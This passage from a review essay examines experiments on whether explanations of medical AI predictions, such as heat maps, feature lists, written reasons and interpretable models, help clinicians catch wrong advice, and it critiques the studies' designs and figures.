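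Every physician saw all four explanations at once, and there was no prediction-only arm, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped anyone reject a dangerous dose. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more often, which casts doubt on questionnaires about usefulness.

### Two studies of melanoma

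The most favourable results come from a German-led team, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, they built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. It names the features it has detected in a lesion and marks where they are. They think this addresses the weakness of ordinary heat maps, which mark a region without showing what the network detected in it.

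This makes the system more than a black box with a post-hoc explanation. In a later paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) call it a concept bottleneck model, which computes its diagnosis from named findings. But for that study they added an output layer and trained it on images with and without labelled findings, because the first version had learned from too few images. If that layer can use information other than the named findings, the list a dermatologist sees no longer fully determines the diagnosis. The results may therefore offer little evidence about post-hoc explanations and only some about interpretable models.

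In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists diagnosed the same lesions first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a prediction and an explanation, with at least two weeks between phases. Chanda and colleagues report that adding explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but they did not report a similar gain in diagnostic accuracy. Greater trust without greater accuracy is not clearly a benefit, since the dermatologists may also have become more confident in wrong diagnoses.

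### The exchange over false confirmation

In a published comment on the 2024 study, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler argued that researchers should distinguish three kinds of error. In a *false confirmation* error, the doctor and the system make the same mistake, so the doctor sees no reason to reconsider. In a *false conflict* error, the doctor is right at first but switches to the system's wrong answer. In a *true conflict* error, the doctor rejects the system's right answer and keeps a wrong one. The first two are forms of over-reliance, and the third is under-reliance.

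Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, their critics, agreed that these errors matter but objected that counting only errors gives an incomplete picture. They added a fourth kind, in which the doctor and the system are both right and the doctor then switches to a wrong diagnosis. They also counted the four matching situations in which the doctor ends up right. Their table covers 1,508 diagnoses by 109 physicians, and adding up its cells gives this result:

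| | System right (1,212 diagnoses) | System wrong (296 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before the advice | 853 (70%) | 146 (49%) |
| Physician right after the explained advice | 994 (82%) | 101 (34%) |

Overall accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. But when the system was wrong, physicians did clearly worse with its advice than alone, abandoning 64 correct diagnoses and correcting 19 wrong ones. The explanations did not prevent this, although the team had designed them specifically for dermatologists.

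Some of the switching is unrelated to the advice, because a doctor who looks at the same lesion two weeks later may change her mind anyway. The fourth kind of error gives an idea of how often this happens. Physicians dropped a correct diagnosis in 58 of 853 cases (7%) when the system gave the same diagnosis, and in 64 of 146 cases (44%) when it gave a wrong one. The lesions the system misdiagnosed were probably also the ones physicians were least sure about, but the advice very likely accounts for much of the difference.

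Physicians and the system tended to fail on the same lesions, although Wies and colleagues call their correctness independent because the physicians made their first diagnosis without advice. Physicians working alone were right 70% of the time on diagnoses the system got right and 49% of the time on those it got wrong. The worked example assumed that doctors were equally good at every case, but in practice they are less accurate on the cases where the hospital most needs them to catch the system's mistakes.

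False confirmation, in which a second opinion seems to support a physician's own wrong conclusion, accounts for 131 of the 413 wrong final diagnoses, nearly a third. An explanation could prevent such an error only by making the physician doubt her conclusion despite that apparent support. That is difficult to do with a list of findings, especially if they match what she thinks she saw.

The critics had also claimed that the best clinicians lose accuracy, and Wies and colleagues found that they did. The 15 best physicians got 26 of 205 diagnoses wrong when working alone and 38 wrong with explained advice. Part of this decline would have happened anyway, because the researchers selected these physicians for doing as well as the system or better, and people who do unusually well on one test tend to do somewhat less well on the next. The same effect favours the 20 weakest physicians, whose accuracy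 rose from 47% to 64%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because they compare explained advice with no advice. Wies and colleagues make one comparison with unexplained advice. In 359 cases, the system was right and the physician's first diagnosis was wrong. Physicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 170 of these cases when the advice had no explanation and in 160 when it had one, so explanations may have slightly reduced under-reliance. Wies and colleagues don't make a similar comparison for wrong advice, which would be needed to show whether explanations helped physicians catch the system's errors.

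### The 2025 study

The second study by the same team did find that dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of melanomas and moles, first with the AI's prediction and then with the prediction and its explanation. Their *balanced accuracy* rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This measure averages sensitivity and specificity, so a dermatologist cannot score well by giving every image the more common diagnosis. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in 80 such studies.

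The gain of 2.8 percentage points is small for an individual dermatologist, equal to less than half an image out of 16. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

The explanations also may not have caused the improvement. The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, and the explained version always came second. They may have remembered a difficult lesion or thought about it in the meantime. A fairer design would give half of them the explained version first, or include a group that saw the plain prediction twice. If that group also improved by two or three points, the explanations would have added nothing.

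An average can't show whether the dermatologists caught more errors, either. As in the worked example, it could rise because they accepted more right advice, rejected more wrong advice, or both. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists, like the intensive-care physicians, looked more often when they disagreed with the system, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as greater mental effort. A doctor who looks harder has a chance to notice that the advice is wrong, but she may still defer to the system.

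### Weighing the evidence

The review by Ud Din and colleagues at first seems much more encouraging than these experiments. It covers 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. Of the 34 that explicitly measured an effect on diagnosis, 23 reported a positive effect, 6 a mixed one, 4 none and 1 a negative one.

Those counts overstate the case for explanations. The reviewers accepted studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI at all, so a study could count as positive just because the AI's predictions were useful. The neurosurgeons' experiment is one of the reviewers' main examples of a positive result, although its heat maps produced no significant gain over the prediction alone. The review also leaves out Jabbour's trial and both melanoma studies, which are among the more informative experiments on the question.

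The results look quite different when the reviewers turn to safety, meaning whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Of the six studies that tested safety explicitly, two found a benefit, one found mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. Both studies that found a benefit tested unusual designs that make readers weigh evidence before settling on an answer, so they offer little support for adding a heat map to a prediction. Six studies are too few to establish that explanations do harm, but they show that researchers have mostly measured whether clinicians like explanations, and seldom whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

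Most of the studies are also small. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The largest study in the review, with 118 participants, was one of those eight, but its participants were not medical experts. Ud Din and colleagues describe it as the only experiment that calculated how many participants it needed before randomly assigning them to different explanations.

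The review covers only medical images. Few of the experiments here involved a SHAP chart or any other feature list for a risk model, which an emergency doctor might see for a patient with pneumonia. She could check a listed blood pressure against the patient's record, which is easier than judging a coloured patch on a scan. It is still unknown whether this makes her better at spotting a wrong prediction, and this can't be inferred from results for heat maps.

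The experiments indicate that clinicians follow wrong advice often enough to do serious damage, and that adding a standard explanation has not reliably stopped them. There is better evidence that explanations slightly improve average accuracy, especially when they use clinical terms, but average accuracy can rise even if clinicians catch fewer of the model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues' confidence interval includes a partial benefit, so it remains unproven, but not ruled out, that explanations reduce the harm from wrong advice.

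### Vignettes and invented errors

Most of these clinicians knew that no patient depended on their answers. In a vignette, a doctor can't return to the bedside, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague. She may rely on the AI more than she would at work because she has little other information, or she may be more careful because she knows researchers are watching her. Nagendran's simulation was more realistic than a written case, but the physicians still couldn't observe the patient over time or consult the rest of the team.

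Doctors may also ignore the software in daily practice. In a study by Carlile and colleagues, described by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading real patients' chest X-rays during the pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The predictions and heat maps arrived together, so the study can't separate their effects. The result suggests that experiments that make people respond to every piece of advice could exaggerate the influence of both.

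Experimenters also decide how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their main set of suggestions wrong, which Sánchez says is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Jabbour and colleagues took half of their AI vignettes from the biased model. Researchers have a good reason to use such high rates, since lower ones would require doctors to read many more cases. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor would have to read 240, on average, to see as many errors as Dratsch's radiologists did.

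The proportion of biased cases in a study can determine whether the AI appears to help or harm. In Jabbour's prediction-only arm, advice from the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and advice from the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If half the cases came from each, the AI would reduce accuracy by 4.2 points on average. If one case in 20 resembled the biased ones, it would raise accuracy by about 2.2 points. Benefit and harm would cancel out at roughly one biased case in five. This calculation assumes that clinicians would respond to each error in the same way however rare it was, and they might not. A doctor may stop checking after months of good advice, or become suspicious of all advice after just seeing several absurd suggestions.

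Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they become better at judging a model's advice, stop reading its explanations, or lose some of their own skill. Experiments that last an hour can't show which of these happens.

They also found no study that measured patient outcomes. In a vignette study, a wrong diagnosis counts as one error whether a doctor would have corrected it the next morning or the patient would have died. To measure how explanations affect patients, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who see the same model's predictions with or without explanations, then compare missed diagnoses, complications and deaths.

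## When do explanations mislead the people who read them?

An explanation can mislead a doctor by sounding right without describing what the model did, by making her more confident but no more accurate, or by supporting something she already wrongly believes. It may also take her attention away from the patient. Trials that compare one explanation with none can't separate these effects, so some researchers have varied the explanation or shown it to people with different amounts of medical training.

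### Written reasons for another model's answer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to judge whether moles in photographs were melanomas. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their own answers without the AI:

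| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, written explanations still had the highest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would keep that lead unless the AI was wrong in more than about 42% of cases. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong at 4.8 points, but its size is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

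The written explanations could not show how the AI had reached its answer, because one neural network made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, then generated reasons for it. In one case, the network misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. GPT-4V rarely described signs of disease that were absent, but it often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, so someone who checked its text against the photograph might have found nothing clearly false.

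When the AI was right but dermatologists rated its explanation as poor, lay people still did about 12 points better with text than with a heat map, which suggests that they weren't responding only to the quality of the content. Xu and colleagues think fluent text persuades because it is easier to follow than a heat map. This is a conjecture, since they did not compare fluent text with clumsy text.

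### Did expertise protect the physicians?

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu's team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Wrong advice from the AI barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. News reports presented the physicians as resistant to the AI's errors. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they were "not tripped up" by incorrect assistance.

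Without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The result therefore doesn't show that they would reject wrong advice on cases they could have solved themselves.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong on two of her cases, she has a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and she could then count as deferential. The definition also tends to select people who are often wrong, which weakens the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

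A comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat more informative, because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. Some of that difference could come from the students' weaker knowledge of skin disease, even if they followed the AI no more often than the physicians did. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI news article, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record how anyone used the explanations.

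Zewe also reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The confidence interval extends about 12.5 points on either side of the 8.1-point difference. Because that range includes zero, adding the written explanation may have made no difference.

### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

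Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to what an explanation contains by corrupting it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using a model that suggests insulin doses for hospital patients. The model's explanations list the items that most affected the suggested dose, such as earlier blood glucose readings.

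Eight clinicians first chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. A panel of experts provided the reference doses.

| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With the suggested dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| With the dose and an explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The extra gain in accuracy from the explanations was not statistically significant, and the clinicians always saw them last, after working through the same cases twice.

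For ten cases, He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations, pairing each feature with another feature's contribution. A high glucose reading might have appeared as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense by accident, and nobody told the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

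This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations and that the content affected them. It doesn't establish how much worse their doses became, because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician could lose points for reasonably becoming less sure of her dose after seeing a nonsensical explanation. The test is also very small, with eight clinicians and ten cases.

Real explanations are more likely to mislead an experienced clinician when they look sensible, and part of He and colleagues' method makes them look more sensible. Their program chooses the explanation that minimizes

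mismatch with the model + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical rule k),

where λₖ sets how strongly the program enforces each rule. A higher λₖ makes the explanation agree better with medical knowledge, possibly at the expense of its fidelity to the model.

In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next suggested dose, which is medically backwards. The team then added a rule that made the explanation show the combination raising the dose, but the dosing model stayed the same. If the original explanation had misrepresented the model, the rule may have corrected it. But if the model had learned the relationship backwards, the new explanation hid an error that a doctor needed to see.

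With the rules, experts judged 74.3% of items correct in feature, direction and size, up from 52.5%. Those ratings measure plausibility, so they would have risen whether the rules corrected the explanation or hid a fault in the model.

### Confidence without accuracy

In the insulin study, explanations also raised the clinicians' average confidence by 0.7 points out of 10, but their doses were not significantly better than those they chose with the AI's suggestion alone. Chanda's 2024 melanoma study had a similar pattern.

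An increase in average confidence is not enough to show that an explanation misled anyone, because more confidence does no harm if it rises mainly when the doctor is right. In Xu's study, written explanations raised physicians' confidence and also brought it closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people who received wrong advice, written explanations made confidence a worse match for accuracy.

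Explanations may also lead people to trust an unreliable system again. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a 2026 study of medical advice from conversational AI, notes that people's trust drops quickly after a system makes errors, and that good explanations may partly compensate for poor reliability. That would help a vendor keep its customers, but a doctor who had rightly stopped trusting an unreliable system would be worse off if an explanation won her back.

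### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Advice from the same language model can mislead doctors more or less depending on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with advice from GPT-4, an older language model. The radiologists typed in diagnoses for 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Those given advice saw either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

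Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. They also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

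| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. They did better with step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 gave slightly more right answers in that format and they accepted more of those answers. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when Spitzer's team looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the format made no significant difference.

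The lists are the clearest example of a misleading format. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses usually accepted the first one even when it was wrong, although in three of those seven cases the right diagnosis was further down. Doctors normally draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't explain why radiologists chose the first diagnosis over the other four. The radiologists rated the AI's help about equally useful in every format, so the hospital would not have discovered the problem with the lists through a satisfaction survey.

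Physicians may not notice how an explanation affects them. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays in *Care to Explain?*. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, saw explanations that either pointed to an area of the X-ray or showed similar images from earlier examinations. The type of explanation affected both their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of it.

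### True facts in support of the wrong drug

A feature list can consist entirely of true facts about a patient and still accompany bad advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had scored each drug as 0, 0.5 or 1 for each patient. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. These are their scores with advice that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from machine-learning models:

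| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a statement that the advice used diagnostic codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians scored significantly lower when they received wrong advice with a feature list than when they received no advice. They did not find a significant difference between wrong advice with a feature list and wrong advice with no explanation, so the wrong advice itself may account for most of the harm. The features came from the patient's history, so a clinician who checked them would have found them there and might have taken them as support for the drug. The experiment didn't test whether this lowered the scores.

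The prescribing rules gave clinicians something more useful to check. For example, one rule favours sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, and a psychiatrist can judge whether the rule is sound and whether it fits the patient. Scores after wrong advice were highest with these rules, but the differences between explanations were again not significant.

### Explanations that agree with the reader

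If doctors trust explanations that match their own reasoning, such explanations could make false confirmation errors more likely. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study, gives some evidence that doctors do trust them. Researchers interviewed radiologists about three ways of explaining an AI system's estimate of how far a cancer had spread, and the radiologists most trusted the explanation closest to clinical reasoning. Explanations of individual lesions raised confidence when they matched what the radiologist had seen and lowered it when they exposed an error.

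In Chanda's 2024 study, dermatologists trusted the system slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs (correlation 0.087). Agreement seems to be a small part of what makes a doctor trust a system. Neither study shows that matching reasons cause doctors to keep a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have changed. To test that, researchers could show doctors the same wrong diagnosis with reasons that either match or contradict their own.

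### Time and attention

In Spitzer's experiment, the case descriptions averaged 55 words, while the AI's lists of diagnoses averaged 209 and its step-by-step reasoning averaged 189. Radiologists therefore had more than three times as much to read from the AI as about the patient. In a busy emergency department, reading that much could take time away from examining patients or talking with them.

The two long formats in Spitzer's study had very different effects, so length alone doesn't explain the results. There is better evidence that detailed explanations are demanding. In the PET-CT interviews, the deepest explanation also required more mental effort. The review by Ud Din and colleagues describes one experiment in which more complex explanations were harder to understand, and another in which what clinicians understood often differed from what they thought they understood.

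None of this shows that reading explanations makes doctors neglect patients. Researchers can't test this with Nagendran's eye-tracking study, because it had no prediction-only arm. They would need to compare how long doctors spend on the patient and the chart with and without an explanation on the screen.

### Can better design prevent this?

*Checkable explanations* refer to something the doctor can inspect herself, such as a lesion on a scan. In the PET-CT study, explanations of individual lesions helped radiologists find errors at particular spots, but not errors in how the system combined the lesions into a cancer stage. A checkable explanation therefore lets the doctor check only part of the prediction. It can also misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

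*Stated uncertainty* could tell doctors when to be careful. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that "fluency is not evidence of correctness" and that explanations should make missing information visible. He warns that a confidence display that ignores gaps in the data may merely reassure its reader. Xu's lay participants lost 14.6 points to wrong advice when they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence, so the confidence figure did not prevent over-reliance. Xu's team recommends showing the AI's uncertainty and fallibility more explicitly for each case, but did not test such a display.

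Changing the wording of the advice has had a clearer effect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. Some received advice from a model deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. When this model recommended an action, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

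Softer wording also seems to weaken good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.7, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.6. Adam and colleagues varied the advice itself, so their result doesn't show that softer wording would make an explanation safer.

Xu's team recommends one remedy most firmly, which is to ask for the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's answer. Among physicians with written explanations, the share the team classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy for physicians or lay people. Giving an answer first is not strong protection against wrong advice either. The lay people who lost 21 points to wrong advice had already given their own answers, and so had the physicians in Wies's melanoma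 data who abandoned correct diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A hospital that asks doctors for their judgement before showing them advice may therefore reduce the influence of bad advice but lose some of the benefit of good advice.

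*Training* has the least direct support. In Jacobs's experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who said they were extremely familiar. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident but less accurate. These self-ratings don't show what a training course would do, but they suggest that teaching doctors to be wary could make them rely on recommendations too little instead of too much.

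*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compares two introductory tutorials for software that assesses lung nodules, with and without explanations. It tests the hypothesis that explanations make radiologists use the AI's recommendations more often. More frequent use helps patients only when the recommendations are right.

### When explanations have helped and harmed

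The most convincing benefit of explanations comes from a task that radiologists could check by eye. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw predictions with explanations had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for a separate group who saw only predictions (the confidence interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms.

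Explanations have been riskier for people who can't judge their content. Lay participants in Xu's study could see the mole but didn't know which irregularities mattered. In He's study, junior clinicians gained the most from sensible explanations and were hurt the most by shuffled ones. Expertise probably helps, but it is unclear how much because the physicians in Xu's study started with low accuracy. Experienced radiologists in Spitzer's study still followed most of the wrong advice presented as a list.

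The effect of an explanation depends largely on whether the advice is correct. When the advice was right, explanations had no clear benefit for the clinicians in Jacobs's study but raised the scores of lay participants in Xu's by several points. When it was wrong, no explanation in these two studies or in Spitzer's clearly made people less likely to follow it than they were with the advice alone. A doctor reading an explanation usually doesn't know whether the advice is right.

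## Do clinicians do better with an interpretable model?

A list of points read from an interpretable model accurately describes that model, so it doesn't give a doctor a false account of how the model made its prediction. But it may not help her notice that the prediction is wrong. The researchers who found the asthma pattern were inspecting a whole model and had time to investigate, while a doctor on a shift has only a few minutes to consider one patient.

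### Similar recordings for EEG readers

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested an interpretable model with clinical staff. The model, a prototype network, sorts EEGs from intensive care into six groups: seizures, four repeating or rhythmic patterns, and everything else. Like seizures, the four patterns raise the risk of disability and death if they persist. They are also hard to classify. Any two of the experts who labelled the data agreed on only about 52% of recordings.

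The model has 45 prototypes, each a real recording from a past patient. Thirty are typical examples, five for each group, and the other 15 fall between two groups. The network turns a new 50-second recording into 1,275 numbers and compares them with each prototype's numbers:

s = 64 × cos θ.

Here θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. The similarity s is 64 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. As in the mammogram model, a match raises the score of the prototype's own group and lowers the others, but a match with an in-between prototype raises two scores. The program then converts the six totals into probabilities.

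The full software shows the three closest prototypes and how many points each one adds. In the experiment, readers saw only the new recording, one comparable prototype and a bar chart of the six probabilities.

Eight people completed the experiment, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings once with the AI and once without, two weeks apart, and were randomly assigned which to do first. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it. Everyone improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. Decisions took an average of 25 seconds without the AI and 32 seconds with it.

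Rudin was one of the paper's two senior authors, and Barnett and colleagues credit the interpretable design with making people and AI work together effectively. The experiment can't show this because it had no group that saw only the model's predictions. A reader who ignored the prototype and chose the tallest bar might have improved just as much. Barnett and colleagues also don't separate the recordings the model got right from those it got wrong, so it is unclear whether readers caught any of its errors. Readers agreed with each other 62% of the time with the AI, up from 47% without it, but this would happen if they were following the same advice, good or bad.

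The gain could also be smaller in practice. The team chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each group. At a second hospital, the "everything else" group made up 60% of recordings, and the model is worst at recognizing that group.

All seven readers who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after using the AI, but the scores give little support for this. The three readers who started with the AI averaged 49% without it two weeks later, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used it.

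### Flat prices with visible workings

To find out whether seeing a model's workings helps, researchers have to keep its predictions the same and change only what people see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw how it worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The first three experiments also compared a model with two features and one with eight.

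People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had accepted their model's price unchanged.

The researchers also included unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value, however few bedrooms there were. People who could see this calculation might have been expected to correct it. In the first experiment, they stayed closer to the bad price than people who saw only the prediction. The later experiments tested when this happens:

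| Experiment | What was different | Did visible workings make people correct large mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actual New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | Prices cut to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | People priced every flat themselves before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without a warning | People no longer had to guess the model's price first | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No clear difference |

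Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers may not notice that the flat is odd. The second is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people guessed what price the model would predict before giving their own. Those who could see the model's workings guessed accurately, so the guess on the screen was too high when they chose their own price. Those with the black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

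Anchoring on that guess can't be the whole cause, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, when people no longer made the guess. The warning's success fits the overload theory. But two coefficients are not much to read, and the number of features did not strongly affect how well people corrected mistakes. Visible arithmetic might also make a high price look justified, though the experiments did not test this. A warning about the layout could help in that case too.

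### From flats to patients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, or people working in medicine, might respond differently. A doctor knows far more about pneumonia than most people know about property prices, and she can examine the patient. But she may also have to read far more than two coefficients, since the pneumonia model has 56 terms.

The kind of mistake probably matters as well. The flat model went wrong because it left out the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, and no single coefficient looks wrong. A medical model that adds up separate effects could underestimate the risk for a patient with a rare combination of findings. Its points would all look reasonable, and the doctor would have to notice that the patient was unusual. The asthma error is easier to see because it appears as a term with the wrong sign. Interpretable models may therefore help clinicians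 notice a wrong term without helping them notice that one is missing.

The same experiments support using interpretable models during development. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual flats by reading their own model. They could see where it would fail from the large value it gave each bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. A developer could use the same kind of knowledge to program a warning for unusual patients. The third experiment suggests that asking doctors for their own estimate before showing them the model's might also help, although the order made no significant difference to accuracy in Xu's dermatology experiments.

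### Data scientists misread both kinds

Developers might read a model's terms more accurately than clinicians do. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with data scientists, using models that predicted from census records who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants had a GAM and its curves, while others had boosted trees explained by SHAP. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

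The researchers planted faults in the data. Much like the missing heart rates in the pneumonia records, the ages of 10% of the high earners were replaced with the average age, 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists the researchers observed noticed the problem. One GAM user saw the jump and wasn't sure why it was there, but concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the study covered, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

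Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found them less demanding. GAM users were also more doubtful about the model when the names were rearranged. This direct comparison with an explained black box is evidence in favour of interpretable models.

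The advantage didn't lead to better decisions about using the model. About two-thirds of the data scientists considered their model ready for deployment, and their ratings did not differ clearly between GAM and SHAP users or between real and rearranged charts. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on the chart for one person meant, and only 1.9% could do so for the curves. Those with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Clinicians will usually have less of that experience, though they know more about what the features mean.

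The survey also can't show why GAM users did better. The two programs draw different charts, and one participant complained that reading a SHAP chart seemed to require calipers. Better SHAP charts might remove some of the GAM users' advantage.

### What a fair comparison would need

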